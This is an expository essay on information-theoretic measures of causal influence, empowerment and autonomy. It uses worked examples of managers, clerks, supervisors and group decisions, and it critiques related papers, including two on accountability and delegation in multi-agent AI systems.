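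The paper accepts another odd result when one cause has several effects. If a manager sends one fair coin toss to ten clerks and they all copy it, the ten arrows from manager to clerks have a combined strength of 10 bits, although the manager generated only one bit. The 10 bits make sense as a measure of how much would go wrong if all ten connections failed, but not as the amount of information the manager supplied.

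### Ghost channels

Cutting a wire feeds the system combinations of inputs that may never occur when the wire is intact. Ay's 2021 measure avoids this by keeping the observed frequencies.

If nobody reads the stamps, no mechanism carries information from stamp to payment, even though the records yield an observational channel p(o|a). Ay calls this a "ghost channel". Reversing a channel also creates a ghost channel. Even if stamps trigger payments, one can calculate the probability of each stamp given a payment from the records, but no mechanism carries information from payments to stamps.

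Ay removes the first kind of ghost by putting actions with the same effect on the outcome into one class. The investigator then conditions on the class instead of the action. Suppose a clerk stamps decisions in red ink for rich applicants and blue for poor ones, but the payments office reads only the word on the stamp. Red and blue approvals belong to one class, and red and blue refusals belong to another. The investigator keeps the word and discards the colour, even if the colour would help predict the payment because it correlates with some other input.

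If [a] is the class that contains a, the revised table is p̂(o|a) = p(o|[a]). Using it in place of p(o|a) gives two new quantities:

$$I(A \to O) = \sum_a p(a)\sum_o \hat p(o \mid a)\log_2\frac{\hat p(o \mid a)}{p(o)}$$

$$I(Z \to O \mid A) = \sum_{a,z} p(a,z)\sum_o p(o \mid a,z)\log_2\frac{p(o \mid a,z)}{\hat p(o \mid a)}$$

Despite the notation, these are not information flows. They obey a causal chain rule, which Ay extends to more than two inputs:

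$$I(A,Z;O) = I(A \to O) + I(Z \to O \mid A)$$

Under Ay's rule, the total information the two inputs provide about the outcome equals the information from stamp differences that affect the outcome, plus the information the command adds. The ordinary chain rule gives the same total but can divide it wrongly. For the clerk with the bad phone line, whose stamps have no effect, the chain rule assigns 0.531 bits to the stamp and only 0.469 to the command, while Ay's rule assigns the whole bit to the command.

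The same change fixes transfer entropy in the copying office. X's next stamp depends on Y's latest one and not on X's own past, so all of X's possible pasts fall into one class. Conditioning on that class has no effect, so the measure equals the mutual information between Y's latest stamp and X's next, which is 1 bit for perfect copying and 0.531 bits for copying with a 10% error rate. In the reversing office, X's latest stamp does affect his next one, so the measure still conditions on it and equals zero. The measure doesn't require imposing a history on X, so it also avoids the problem that reduced the information flow to zero.

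However, Ay's measure assigns zero to both clerks in the diamond. Their shares add up to the ordinary mutual information between the copies and the flag, which is zero because the flag never goes up. The measure also assigns zero to the dispatcher who prevents every crash. Cutting an arrow gives 1 bit for each clerk and for the dispatcher, because it accounts for what would happen if a clerk's copy or the dispatcher's choice stopped reaching its target.

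Ay's shares can also depend on which input comes first in the chain rule. Suppose again that the clerk copies the manager perfectly, while the payments office follows the stamp on a fraction q of the files and the manager's direct command on the rest. Cutting the arrow from stamp to payment makes the payment differ from the command on a fraction q/2 of all files, so the arrow's strength is −log2(1 − q/2).

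| Share of payments that follow the stamp | Information flow | Strength of the arrow | Ay's measure, stamp first | Ay's measure, stamp second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| 10% | 0.007 bits | 0.074 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 50% | 0.189 bits | 0.415 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 90% | 0.714 bits | 0.862 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 100% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |

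At either end of the table, the payments office ignores one of the two inputs, and Ay's measure assigns the full bit to the other regardless of their order. In between, both inputs affect the payment but always agree, so either one alone predicts it. The measure then assigns the whole bit to whichever input the investigator puts first, and can't show how much of the clerk's apparent influence belongs to the manager he obeys.

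## Controllers and subordinates: who gets credit for an outcome

Suppose a manager orders a payment, his clerk stamps the file, and the money goes out. Each one's share of the credit depends on what would happen if the clerk disobeyed, and on how often he does. Four example offices cover the main possibilities. In each, the manager's command Z is equally likely to be "approve" or "refuse".

The bystander copies every command perfectly, but nobody reads his stamp and the payment follows the command directly (A = Z, O = Z). The relay also copies perfectly, but the payment follows his stamp (A = Z, O = A). The partly compliant clerk's stamp also decides the payment, but he departs from the command on one file in ten, whichever command he receives. In the override office, the clerk copies perfectly, and a supervisor compares each stamp with the command and reverses the payment if they differ.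 Her correction B is 1 if she reverses the payment and 0 otherwise, so A = Z, B = A XOR Z and O = A XOR B.

The figures below are in bits. They are calculations from the definitions, not results of published experiments.

| Case | I(A;O) | Total flow from A | Flow from A, imposing Z | Capacity from A | Flow from Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bystander | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Relay | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
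| Partly compliant | 1 | 1 | 0.469 | 1 | 0.531 |
| Override | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In all four offices, the stamp matches the payment on every file and approvals are as common as refusals, so the mutual information between them is 1 bit. The bystander has no influence, for the same reason that the clerk on the bad phone line has none. The whole bit comes from the manager.

In the offices of the relay and the partly compliant clerk, every payment follows its stamp, so the channel has no errors and a capacity of 1 bit. The total flow is also 1 bit because both stamps are equally common. As with the earlier copyists, once the command is imposed, the only remaining variation comes from departures from it. This leaves 0 bits for the relay and h(0.1) = 0.469 bits for the partly compliant clerk.

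The relay transmits the manager's commands without error, so the information flow from his commands to the payments is 1 bit. The partly compliant clerk has a 10% error rate, which reduces the flow to 0.531 bits.

In the override office, suppose an outsider stamps "refused" on a claim that the manager approved. The supervisor notices the mismatch and reverses the refusal, so the money goes out after all. In symbols:

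$$O = A \oplus (A \oplus Z) = Z$$

The payment follows the command whatever the stamp, so the clerk gets zero in every column that involves intervention.

Total flow and capacity agree in every row only because the commands are evenly split.

The manager's flow and the clerk's flow with the command imposed add up to 1 bit in every row. Flows don't generally add up this way, but here nothing influences the command, and the command is the only common cause of stamp and payment. So the two flows equal I(Z;O) and I(A;O|Z), which obey the ordinary chain rule. An investigator who has the manager's commands on file can therefore calculate both flows without intervening.

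### A supervisor who never has to act

The bystander and the clerk in the override office have identical rows, but the clerk's stamp would decide the payment if the supervisor weren't there, while nobody reads the bystander's stamp. Freezing the supervisor's correction at 0 (imposing B) makes the payment follow the clerk's stamp and raises the clerk's flow to 1 bit. The bystander has no supervisor, and holding anything else in his office fixed would not give his stamp an effect.

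The supervisor's context-dependent empowerment is 1 bit, because she can bring about either outcome if she knows the stamp. Her other measures are all zero. The clerk never disobeys, so the supervisor never reverses a payment, and her correction B is 0 on every file. Her mutual information with the payments is zero, and so is her flow. Cutting the arrow from her correction to the payment also gives zero, because the replacement values come from the same distribution as the real ones and are therefore also all 0. Her context-free capacity is zero because half the payments would go out whether she reversed all of them or none.

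Her effect on the office shows up in the clerk's figures instead: his flow is 1 bit with her correction frozen and zero without.

Most supervisors check only some of the files. If a supervisor checks a random half of them, the clerk's capacity is 0.189 bits, the same as that of the clerk whose stamp the payments office followed half the time.

Suppose this clerk also departs from the command on 10% of files. The supervisor catches half of these departures, so payments differ from commands on 5% of files. The manager's flow is now 1 − h(0.05) = 0.714 bits, up from 0.531 when nobody checked. The clerk's flow with the command imposed has fallen from 0.469 bits to h(0.05) − 0.1 = 0.186. We subtract 0.1 because, on the 10% of files where he departs from the command, his stamp doesn't determine whether the supervisor catches him.

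### Why an obedient relay keeps its full empowerment

Intervention clears the bystander of any influence, but it gives the relay a full bit of empowerment, as much as a clerk who decides every claim himself. This follows from three premises:

1. Empowerment over the payment depends only on the table p(o|do(a)).
2. To get that table, an investigator replaces the mechanism that produces the stamp, p(a|z), with a fixed value and leaves every other mechanism alone.
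3. The clerk's obedience lies entirely in p(a|z).

Two clerks who differ only in how obedient they are must therefore have the same empowerment.

In a causal model of the kind that Ay and Polani use, the relay's undisturbed office has three factors:

$$p(z,a,o) = p(z)\,p(a \mid z)\,p(o \mid a)$$

Setting the stamp removes the middle one:

$$p(z,o \mid do(a)) = p(z)\,p(o \mid a)$$

The missing factor is the one that made the clerk a relay. In the bystander's office, we want to delete the arrow from command to stamp, because it was half of the reason stamps matched payments. But deleting that arrow in the relay's office also removes the clerk's subordination.

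The premise about obedience is the easiest to dispute, because some obedience is enforced by something other than the clerk. In the override office, the supervisor enforces the command after the clerk has stamped the file, so she can still enforce it after an intervention on the stamp. A subordinate's empowerment therefore falls when a controller acts on the results of the subordinate's choices, through corrections, vetoes or a bank's refusal to release the money, but not when the controller acts on the choice itself, through orders, training or the threat of dismissal.

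The relay's full bit correctly measures what a thief could do with the relay's stamp, but it's a poor guide to who decided the claims.

### Holding the command fixed

When the command is imposed, the information flow is zero for the relay and 0.469 bits for the partly compliant clerk, so it seems to measure discretion. It is also zero for the bystander, so it has to be read together with capacity. A clerk with no capacity is powerless. If he has capacity but no flow once the command is fixed, he could change the payments but does so only on orders. If he has both, some of the variation in payments comes from him.

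But the measure captures how much the stamp can still vary once the command is fixed, which isn't quite the same as disobedience. Suppose a clerk always stamps the opposite of the command. The command fully determines his stamp, so his flow is h(1) = 0, the same as for the perfect relay. A manager who found this out could get whatever he wanted by ordering the reverse.

The same treatment would also deny the manager credit. If someone imposes the relay's stamp, the command makes no difference to the payment, and the manager's flow is zero. When the command is fixed, however, the stamp doesn't vary but would affect the payment if it did, whereas when the stamp is fixed, the command still varies but cannot affect the payment. On capacity alone, then, the relay would get more credit than the manager. The reason for discounting the relay is that the variation started with the manager and passed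 through the relay.

The manager is the starting point only because the example stops with him. Suppose he copies a directive D from a minister. Imposing D reduces his flow to zero, just as imposing Z did for the clerk. If the minister always does what the polls suggest, imposing the polls reduces her flow to zero too. In a world without randomness, imposing everything upstream does this to everyone. So a figure for discretion makes sense only relative to a particular controller. A clerk can have no discretion relative to his manager while the manager has plenty relative to the minister.

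### Slips and reasons

The partly compliant clerk gets 0.469 bits whatever his reason for departing from the command. The manager may be deciding claims from one-page summaries that reverse the facts in one file in ten, and the clerk may be correcting those decisions after reading the original papers. Or the clerk may be careless. A worn-out stamping machine that misprints one command in ten would also get 0.469 bits, although it has no discretion, and repairing it would reduce the figure to zero.

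One remedy is to count only the subordinate's private inputs, the causes of his action that don't come from the controller, and to exclude noise. Let X be 1 if the summary is wrong and 0 otherwise, with X independent of the command. For the careful clerk, A = Z XOR X. The total flow from X to the payment is zero, because a wrong summary turns refusals into payments as often as payments into refusals. With the command imposed, the flow from X is 0.469 bits. For the careless clerk and the machine, this second flow is zero because neither responds to the papers.

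The two approaches differ even more if the careful clerk also makes slips, at random, on 5% of files. He then departs from the command on 14% of files (a wrong summary without a slip, or a slip without a wrong summary). The flow from his stamp, imposing the command, rises from 0.469 to h(0.14) = 0.584 bits, while the flow from X falls to h(0.14) − h(0.05) = 0.298 bits. His slips therefore make him look more independent if we measure from the stamp and less independent if we measure from what he read. The second result is surely the better one.

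The drawback is that someone has to find out what the subordinate responds to and decide which of those inputs count. For example, a clerk who approves more claims after lunch and a clerk who takes bribes are both responding to private inputs.

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) suggests what such a list might contain. It considers AI systems in which a supervisor model hands out subtasks to other models, and applies a framework from economics in which a principal delegates work to an agent who knows things the principal doesn't and may have different goals. The things a supervisor can't easily see include a sub-agent's weights, its reasoning traces and the text in its context window.

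Information can be hidden from a supervisor without giving the sub-agent discretion. A sub-agent may have read a document that the supervisor hasn't, but not use it. Its weights shape every response it gives, but they don't change between tasks, so no information flows from them.

A subordinate whose actions are hidden doesn't necessarily have discretion either. Rauba and colleagues give the example of a gold mine whose owner can't see whether an employee works hard. Hard work leads to a good find two times in three, and shirking one time in three. On a fixed wage, the employee shirks. A $100 bonus for a good find makes hard work worthwhile for the employee and raises the owner's expected profit from $1,000 to about $1,433.

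Suppose the owner picks one of the two contracts by tossing a coin. The owner cannot see the employee's effort but can predict it exactly from the contract, so the employee transmits the owner's choice without loss. The flows from effort to gold and from contract to gold are both 1 − h(1/3) = 0.082 bits. With the contract imposed, the flow from effort to gold is zero, because the contract already fixes the effort. An owner who sets the right incentive therefore has as much control over the gold as one whose orders the employee always obeys.

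### Limits on disobedience

Another remedy is to keep capacity but count only feasible actions. Given the command, the relay then has 1 bit of empowerment if disobedience counts as feasible for a clerk who would lose his job over it, and 0 bits if it does not.

Limiting how often the clerk can disobey allows for values in between. Suppose the manager tolerates departures from his commands on a share δ of files and dismisses anyone who exceeds it. If the payment follows the stamp, the clerk's capacity given the command is

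$$\max_{P(A \neq Z)\,\le\,\delta} I(A;O \mid Z) = h(\delta), \qquad \delta \le \tfrac12$$

With a tolerance of one file in ten, this gives 0.469 bits. The figure is the same for a clerk who always obeys and one who uses his whole allowance, because it measures the latitude the manager grants. The flow with the command imposed measures how much of that latitude the clerk uses, which is zero for the first clerk and 0.469 bits for the second.

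Restricting the actions doesn't help with noise, though. The worn-out machine can behave in only one way, so its capacity over feasible policies equals its causal information flow, which still includes the misprints.

### Measures of autonomy

Researchers in artificial life ran into similar difficulties when they tried to say what makes an organism or a robot autonomous. Nils Bertschinger, Eckehard Olbrich and colleagues, among them Ay, put forward what they called a tentative measure in *Autonomy* (2008). It concerns the influence that a system has on its own next state, whether or not that state affects anything else. Albantakis (2021), in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, writes it as a difference between two entropies, where V is the state of the system, E is the state of its environment and m is how far back the investigator looks:

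$$\mathcal{A}_m = H(V_t \mid E_{t-1},\dots,E_{t-m}) - H(V_t \mid V_{t-1},E_{t-1},\dots,E_{t-m})$$

The first entropy is high if the environment's recent history leaves the system's state uncertain. The second is low if also knowing the system's own previous state removes most of that uncertainty. The value is therefore high only if the environment doesn't determine what the system does and the system isn't behaving at random.

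The clerk's stamp is the system here, and the manager is its environment. Each day the manager chooses a command by coin toss, and the clerk carries it out the next day. If the clerk relays every command correctly, both entropies are zero, so he has no autonomy. If he misprints one command in ten, both are 0.469 bits, and the difference is again zero. The measure thus correctly gives an unreliable clerk no autonomy, provided that his misprints are independent of one another.

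It doesn't deal with accidents that last. Suppose a factory crossed the wires of half its stamping machines, so that those machines reverse every command. Someone who knows all the commands but not the wiring has 1 bit of uncertainty about today's stamp. Comparing yesterday's stamp with the command behind it reveals the wiring and removes that uncertainty. If m is at least 2, the machine therefore scores a full bit of autonomy because of a mistake at the factory. Albantakis similarly warns that with a long enough history the measure may capture only random noise inside the system.

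When the history is short, the measure counts memory as autonomy. Suppose a relay keeps a note of each command for an extra day before stamping it, and the note is part of its state. If an investigator looks back only one day, the manager's last command doesn't predict the stamp but the note does, so the measure is 1 bit. If the investigator looks back two days, the history includes the command recorded in the note, and the measure drops to zero. *Autonomy* (Bertschinger, 2009), a short summary of the work, reports a close relationship between autonomy and memory in simple systems.

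Albantakis found something similar in small neural networks with up to four internal units. She evolved them in computer simulations to follow a path marked with turn signals, and analysed the 97 that completed every training path. Some had evolved with signals that always meant the same thing, and their autonomy was close to zero when she took four steps of sensor history into account. The others had evolved with signals whose meaning changed from trial to trial, so it helped to work out the current meaning and remember it. These networks had about 1 bit of autonomy, which was probably the remembered meaning of the signals, learned from their surroundings.

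Albantakis argues that memory frees a system from its immediate environment, and that a measure of autonomy shouldn't discount it entirely. That seems right for a clerk who handles cases his manager never sees, using rules the manager taught him years ago. But if the history used in the measure goes back far enough to include those lessons, the clerk is treated as only passing on what he was taught.

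Conditioning on the environment is a mistake when the system controls the environment, because doing so removes the system's own influence. For a system in full control, *Autonomy* recommends ignoring the environment and using I(V_{t−1};V_t), the mutual information between consecutive states. The hard cases are those where influence could run either way. Ay, Bertschinger and colleagues called this issue "the attribution of control" in an earlier working paper.

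The copying and reversing offices, where transfer entropy failed, also show this problem. Each clerk repeats the other's last stamp in the copying office and reverses his own in the reversing office, but the two offices produce the same records. If one clerk is the system and the other is his environment, conditioning on the environment gives zero autonomy in both offices, because the other clerk's last stamp is enough to predict the first clerk's next one. Ignoring the environment gives 1 bit in both.

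The causal version of the measure resolves this if the investigator knows how the clerks interact. She sets the clerk's previous stamp from outside, using each stamp as often as he does, and sees whether his next stamp changes. It changes in the reversing office, which gives 1 bit, but not in the copying office, which gives zero.

Even the causal version has trouble when system and environment affect the outcome only in combination. Suppose the manager's command is either "carry on", which tells the clerk to repeat his last stamp, or "switch", which tells him to change it. If we know the command, the last stamp determines the next one, so the clerk's autonomy is 1 bit. If we don't, the last stamp doesn't help predict the next one, so his autonomy is zero. *Autonomy* accepts that, in such cases, causation can't be attributed to either side alone.

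In Albantakis's networks, the causal measure varied widely among agents that had evolved for the same version of the task, while the observational measure hardly varied. She concludes that two systems can behave the same way but differ in autonomy. Part of the contrast may arise because her causal measure also weights all states equally instead of by how often they occur.

Autonomy doesn't imply influence over outcomes. A bystander who decides each claim by his own rule can be fully autonomous without affecting any payment, while the relay affects payments without being autonomous. To credit a subordinate with an outcome, an investigator needs to show both that the action originated with him and that it affected the outcome.

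### When a supervisor and an AI agree

The confusion between copying and sharing a source has reached proposals for governing AI. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, an April preprint, define the "epistemic autonomy" of an AI agent as

$$\alpha^E = 1 - \frac{I(B_a;B_h)}{H(B_a)}$$

Here B_a stands for the agent's beliefs and B_h for its human supervisor's. In the paper's interpretation, a value of 0 means that human input fully determines the agent's beliefs, and 1 means that the two sets of beliefs are informationally independent.

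Suppose an AI and a doctor each choose between two equally common diagnoses, and they agree on 90% of patients. Their mutual information is 0.531 bits, so the AI's epistemic autonomy is 0.469. But they could have come to agree in several ways. Replacing the mutual information with the flow from the doctor's beliefs to the AI's separates some of them:

| How the beliefs come to match | Epistemic autonomy | The same formula with information flow |
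|---|---|---|
| The AI copies the doctor, with one error in ten | 0.469 | 0.469 |
| The doctor copies the AI, with one error in ten | 0.469 | 1 |
| Both read the same lab result, and one of them misreads it one time in ten | 0.469 | 1 |

If the doctor approved everything the AI suggested without scrutiny, the AI's epistemic autonomy would be zero, the same value as for an AI that human input fully determines. Shared sources are also a realistic possibility, because Tibebu and Shemtaga's model includes observations that all the agents can see. They could have avoided the problem by using the do() notation, which they use elsewhere in the paper to define an agent's causal effect.

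They could argue in defence that they need the quantity for a different purpose. The paper sets out four rules for dividing responsibility. Only agents with a causal effect on the outcome can bear any, no agent's share can exceed the probability that agent could have assigned to the outcome beforehand, at least one share must reach a minimum, and the shares must add up to 1. Its theorem states that no division satisfies all four rules when humans and AI agents form a feedback loop and the AI agents are too autonomous. The second rule depends on foresight, and mutual information is a sensible starting point for measuring that, since a doctor who reads the same lab result as the AI can anticipate its diagnosis as well as a doctor who dictated the diagnosis.

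Even so, the proof seems to go wrong when it converts information into probability. It caps each agent's foresight at 1 minus the autonomy of the least autonomous AI in the loop. But if an outcome happens nine times in ten, someone with no information about the other agents can still assign it a 90% probability.

The choice of measure also affects the paper's conclusion that transparency can't restore accountability at a fixed level of autonomy. Suppose the hospital gives the doctor a screen that shows the AI's current diagnosis. The AI forms its beliefs as before, but the doctor's beliefs now match them more closely, so the AI's epistemic autonomy falls. Tibebu and Shemtaga recognise this effect of transparency tools and class it as a reduction in autonomy. In one of their examples, a trading system has an autonomy of 0.700 and the limit is 0.667, so a screen that lowered epistemic autonomy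 by 5% would bring it within the limit. Under an interventional definition, the system's autonomy would not have changed, and the natural conclusion would be that transparency had restored accountability.

The 0.700 is the product of epistemic autonomy and "executive autonomy", the probability that an agent acts outside what its supervisor would approve. Executive autonomy is 0 for the relay, 0.1 for the partly compliant clerk and 1 for the spiteful clerk. The flow with the command imposed was the same for the spiteful clerk as for the relay. But executive autonomy is also 0 for a clerk who never sees the commands and reaches the same decisions on his own.

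The paper's rules settle some questions about credit in the four offices. The bystander and the clerk in the override office have no causal effect on the payment, so they can't bear any responsibility. Neither can the supervisor, because reversing payments blindly would leave the chance of payment at one half. The manager bears all of it. In the relay's office, the manager and clerk each have a full causal effect and can each foresee the payment with certainty, so any division of responsibility between them satisfies all four rules, as long as the minimum share is no more than half. Either the manager or the clerk who followed his orders could bear all of it.

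## Groups and their members

Many decisions involve more than one person, such as payments that need two signatures or a committee vote. A group's empowerment over an outcome is the capacity of the channel from all its members' actions, taken together, to that outcome. This needs no new definition because, as Salge and colleagues note, an investigator can always treat several actuators (the parts of an agent that act on the world) as one. Dividing the group's empowerment among its members is harder than defining it.

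### Shares that don't add up

Suppose Ann stands at the lower switch of the staircase light and Ben at the upper one. The light is on when the switches are in different positions, so O = A1 XOR A2. Ann and Ben each toss their own coin to set their switch, so they have no common source, unlike the clerks in the diamond.

As before, Ann has 0 bits of empowerment if she doesn't know what Ben has done and 1 bit if she can see his switch. The same goes for Ben. Together they have 1 bit, because they can turn the light on or off as they please. Their individual figures add up to 0 bits if neither can see the other's switch and 2 bits if both can, so neither sum matches the pair's empowerment. The chain rule for mutual information gives the right total, but it assigns 0 bits to whichever switch the investigator counts first and 1 bit to the other.

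Now suppose a payment needs both their signatures. In symbols, O = A1 AND A2, where 1 stands for signing or paying. Ben signs half the claims at random, and Ann doesn't know which. Without her signature the money never goes out, and with it the money goes out half the time. She transmits the most information by signing two claims in five, so that one claim in five leads to a payment:

$$C = h(0.2) - 0.4\,h(0.5) = 0.722 - 0.4 = \log_2\tfrac54 = 0.322 \text{ bits}$$

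Ann has 1 bit of empowerment if Ben signs everything, because payment then depends only on whether she signs, and 0 bits if he signs nothing. The pair has 1 bit, because together they can pay or refuse any claim.

If Ann can see whether Ben has signed, she has 1 bit on half the claims and none on the rest, an average of 0.5. Ben would also have 0.5 bits if he could see whether she had signed. These add up to the pair's 1 bit only by coincidence. If both signed 90% of claims, each would have 0.9 bits and the pair would still have 1.

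### Four assumptions about the other members

None of these figures describes Ann alone. To work out what happens when she acts, an investigator has to assume something about Ben:

$$p(o \mid do(a_1)) = \sum_{a_2} p(a_2 \mid do(a_1))\,p(o \mid a_1,a_2)$$

The factor p(a2|do(a1)) is the probability that Ben takes action a2 when someone sets Ann's action to a1. If the investigator fixes Ben's action, that action has probability 1. If the investigator lets Ben act as he usually does and he can't see what Ann does, the factor is p(a2). If he can react to Ann's action, the factor varies with a1.

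How other members react can raise or lower a member's empowerment. Suppose Ben waits for Ann to act and then copies her. If a payment needs both their signatures, it goes through exactly when Ann signs, so she has 1 bit of empowerment. But if each controls one of two switches for a staircase light, and the light is on only when the switches differ, Ben's copying keeps the light off whatever Ann does, so she has 0 bits.

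The investigator can also let the two members plan together by maximising over all joint distributions p(a1,a2). The result is the pair's empowerment.

| What the investigator assumes about Ben | The question this answers | Light | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| He is held fixed, and Ann knows his action | What could Ann change, given what Ben has done? | 1 bit | 1 bit if he signs, 0 if he doesn't |
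| He keeps to his habits (a coin toss) | What could Ann change without knowing what Ben will do this time? | 0 bits | 0.322 bits |
| He reacts by copying her | What could Ann change once Ben has responded? | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| The two coordinate | What could Ann and Ben bring about together? | 1 bit | 1 bit |

When a company requires both Ann and Ben to sign each payment, an auditor needs to calculate empowerment for Ann alone and for the pair. If Ben refuses to sign anything fraudulent, Ann has 0 bits of empowerment over fraudulent payments, which is the purpose of the rule. An auditor who saw only the pair's figure would miss this protection and think the rule useless. But Ann's figure alone would lead the auditor to trust the rule too much, because if she and Ben collude, they have 1 bit together and the rule gives no protection.

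The choice also matters when one of the agents is a machine. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, a person's table of effects averages over the robot's actions under its policy, including any reactions the policy contains. The same person can therefore have different empowerment next to a different robot.

### What coordination adds

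How much a group gains from coordinating depends on how its members' actions combine. Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv (2012) studied this in *Perception-Action Loops of Multiple Agents*. They describe two agents in the same world as two senders on one channel, because both agents' actions have to pass through the next state of the environment before either agent can sense the effects. They compare two capacities:

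$$C_{\text{total}} = \max_{p(a_1)p(a_2)} I(A_1,A_2;O) \qquad C_{\text{joint}} = \max_{p(a_1,a_2)} I(A_1,A_2;O)$$

The total capacity is the most that agents can transmit if they act independently, and the joint capacity is the most they can transmit if they coordinate. For the light and for the two signatures, both capacities are 1 bit, so coordination does not increase capacity.

In the tie-break office, a coin toss decides the payment if the two clerks disagree. Capdepuy and colleagues analyse the same arrangement as an abstract channel. If the clerks act independently, they do best by each approving half the claims, but then they disagree on half the claims and the coin toss adds noise, so their total capacity is 0.5 bits. If they coordinate so that they always agree, their capacity is 1 bit. Capdepuy and colleagues searched a large set of channels numerically and found none in which coordination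 more than doubled the capacity, but they had no proof that it never could.

A small amount of coordination can also raise a group's capacity by slightly more than the information its members' actions share. Suppose the payments office records how many of two clerks approved a claim: none, one or both. With independent coin tosses, one approval is twice as common as either of the other counts, and the capacity is 1.5 bits. If the clerks agree two times in three, the three counts are equally common and the capacity is log2 3 = 1.585 bits. The clerks' actions then share 0.082 bits, but the capacity rises by 0.085 bits. Capdepuy and colleagues expected the amount of coordination to limit the gain, and they could only conjecture why it didn't.

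Coordination has to come from somewhere, though. In their model it comes from a common source C that both agents can see, and they prove that the source adds nothing once it is known:

$$\max I(A_1,A_2;O \mid C) = C_{\text{total}}$$

In the tie-break office, the two clerks could coordinate by copying the manager's command. They would then transmit 1 bit to the payments, but all of it would come from the manager, as it does with a single relay. The most they could contribute beyond his command is still 0.5 bits. So coordination can increase how much a group can affect an outcome, but it can't increase how much information the group originates.

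Capdepuy and colleagues also placed two agents on a strip of tiles where they couldn't occupy the same tile. If each agent had to move left or right, the pair had 2 bits with or without coordination. Allowing them to stay put as well made coordination useful, but only when they were close enough to get in each other's way:

| Starting position, with the option to stay put | Acting independently | Coordinated |
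|---|---|---|
| Touching | 2.5 bits | 2.58 bits |
| One empty tile between them | 2.92 bits | 3 bits |
| Two empty tiles between them | 3.17 bits | 3.17 bits |

The gains here are under 0.1 bits, far less than the doubling in the tie-break office. All these results cover a single step from a known starting position, and Capdepuy and colleagues were unsure how far the findings extend to longer interactions.

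### The value of company

In *Maximization of Potential Information Flow as a Universal Utility for Collective Behaviour* (2007), Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv asked whether an agent that maximizes only its own empowerment has any reason to seek out other agents. They first put two agents on an 8 × 8 grid whose edges wrap around. Each agent sensed its own position and between 0 and 6 bits of the other's. More bits raised empowerment if the agents could collide, but made no difference if they couldn't.

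They conclude that agents gain from interacting and sharing information. I think this is partly because they used context-free empowerment, which doesn't let an agent use what it senses before it acts. The extra bits could therefore only add detail to the sensor reading afterwards, which can never lower capacity. The values were also tiny, below 0.016 bits, because the context-free measure combines all the starting positions. An agent's final position reveals almost nothing about its last move if it could have started anywhere.

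In the second experiment, up to about a hundred agents moved at random on a larger grid, and each agent's empowerment was calculated with the others still moving that way. Empowerment was highest at an intermediate density, because an agent can't move in a dense crowd and has little effect on what it senses in an empty world. But these agents' sensors only counted nearby agents, so an agent on its own would have had zero empowerment however freely it could move. If the sensors had reported the agent's own position, empowerment could have been highest for an agent on its own.

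In the third experiment, the agents' habits changed. A thousand agents on a 100 × 100 grid each counted the others in the 7 × 7 square around them. After every million moves, the program recalculated the empowerment of each sensor reading from all the moves so far, and the agents moved towards the readings with the highest values. Dense clusters formed, some surrounded by a membrane-like ring of agents. In one run, empowerment rose quickly between about the 65th and the 130th recalculation as the agents became more organised. None of the structures lasted, because the agents' new behaviour changed the statistics it was based on.

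### Other agents as interference

Random moves poorly represent the behavior of agents that pursue their own goals. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) calculates every agent's empowerment simultaneously. Each agent tries to control its own future state, and the other agents' actions interfere with its signal. In the tile experiment, by contrast, both agents' actions led to one shared outcome.

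In the simplest case, two agents each push in one direction, and agent 1 has an empowerment of

$$\mathfrak{E}_1 = \tfrac12\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{g^2P_1}{\sigma^2+k^2P_2}\right)$$

Here P1 and P2 limit the variance of the agents' pushes, and so how strongly they can push. The effects of agent 1's and agent 2's pushes on agent 1's state are g and k, and σ² is the variance of the noise in agent 1's sensor. Suppose g = 1, P1 = 3 and σ² = 1. If agent 2 has no effect, agent 1 has ½ log2 4 = 1 bit of empowerment. If agent 2's pushes add noise with variance 2, agent 1 has ½ log2 2 = 0.5 bits.

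An agent that can push in several directions has to divide its budget among them. The best division follows a rule called water-filling. The budget is like water poured into a trough with an uneven floor, where each section is a direction and the floor is higher where noise is worse or the agent's pushes have less effect. The depth of the water in each section is that direction's share of the budget, so the direction with the lowest floor gets the most, and any direction whose floor is above the waterline gets nothing.

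Each agent's pushes raise the floor for the others, so Shah and colleagues run water-filling repeatedly. Each agent in turn finds its best division given the others' latest ones, until no division changes. The result is a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can raise its empowerment by changing only its own behaviour. To keep the calculation manageable, they treat the agents' actions as small pushes to the path the system would follow if no agent acted.

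A group can have more than one equilibrium, and a member's empowerment can differ between them. In one equilibrium on the staircase, Ben leaves his switch alone and Ann sets hers by tossing a coin. Ann has 1 bit and Ben has 0, which he can't improve because Ann's coin toss hides the effect of anything he does. Swapping their roles gives a second equilibrium. In a third, both toss coins and have 0 bits each. Shah and colleagues cite conditions under which their procedure always reaches the same equilibrium, but those conditions concern channels with continuous signals and don't cover the staircase.

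The method also uses two different assumptions about the other agents, neither of which describes what they actually do. When an agent measures its empowerment, it assumes the others choose among their options at random, within their budgets. When it chooses an action, it assumes the others do nothing and picks the action that would leave it with the most empowerment at the next step.

### Two pendulums and a flock

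Shah and colleagues first tested two pendulums with an elastic tendon joining their tips. Each agent could twist only its own hinge and sense only its own angle. The agents looked 1.3 seconds ahead. The researchers varied the maximum torque (twisting force) of each agent and recorded which pendulums ended up within 1 radian, or about 57 degrees, of upright.

When one agent was much stronger, it tended to swing upright and stay there while the tendon held the weaker one back. When their strengths were similar, both could get upright together. Each then had high empowerment, though generally less than an agent that dominated a weaker partner. Neither agent got upright with a torque limit below about 0.5.

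Nobody gives orders in this system; both agents follow the same rule, and one dominates only because it is stronger. Like the supervisor in the override office, the tendon affects the results of the weaker agent's pushes but not which pushes it chooses, so measuring empowerment can detect this kind of dominance.

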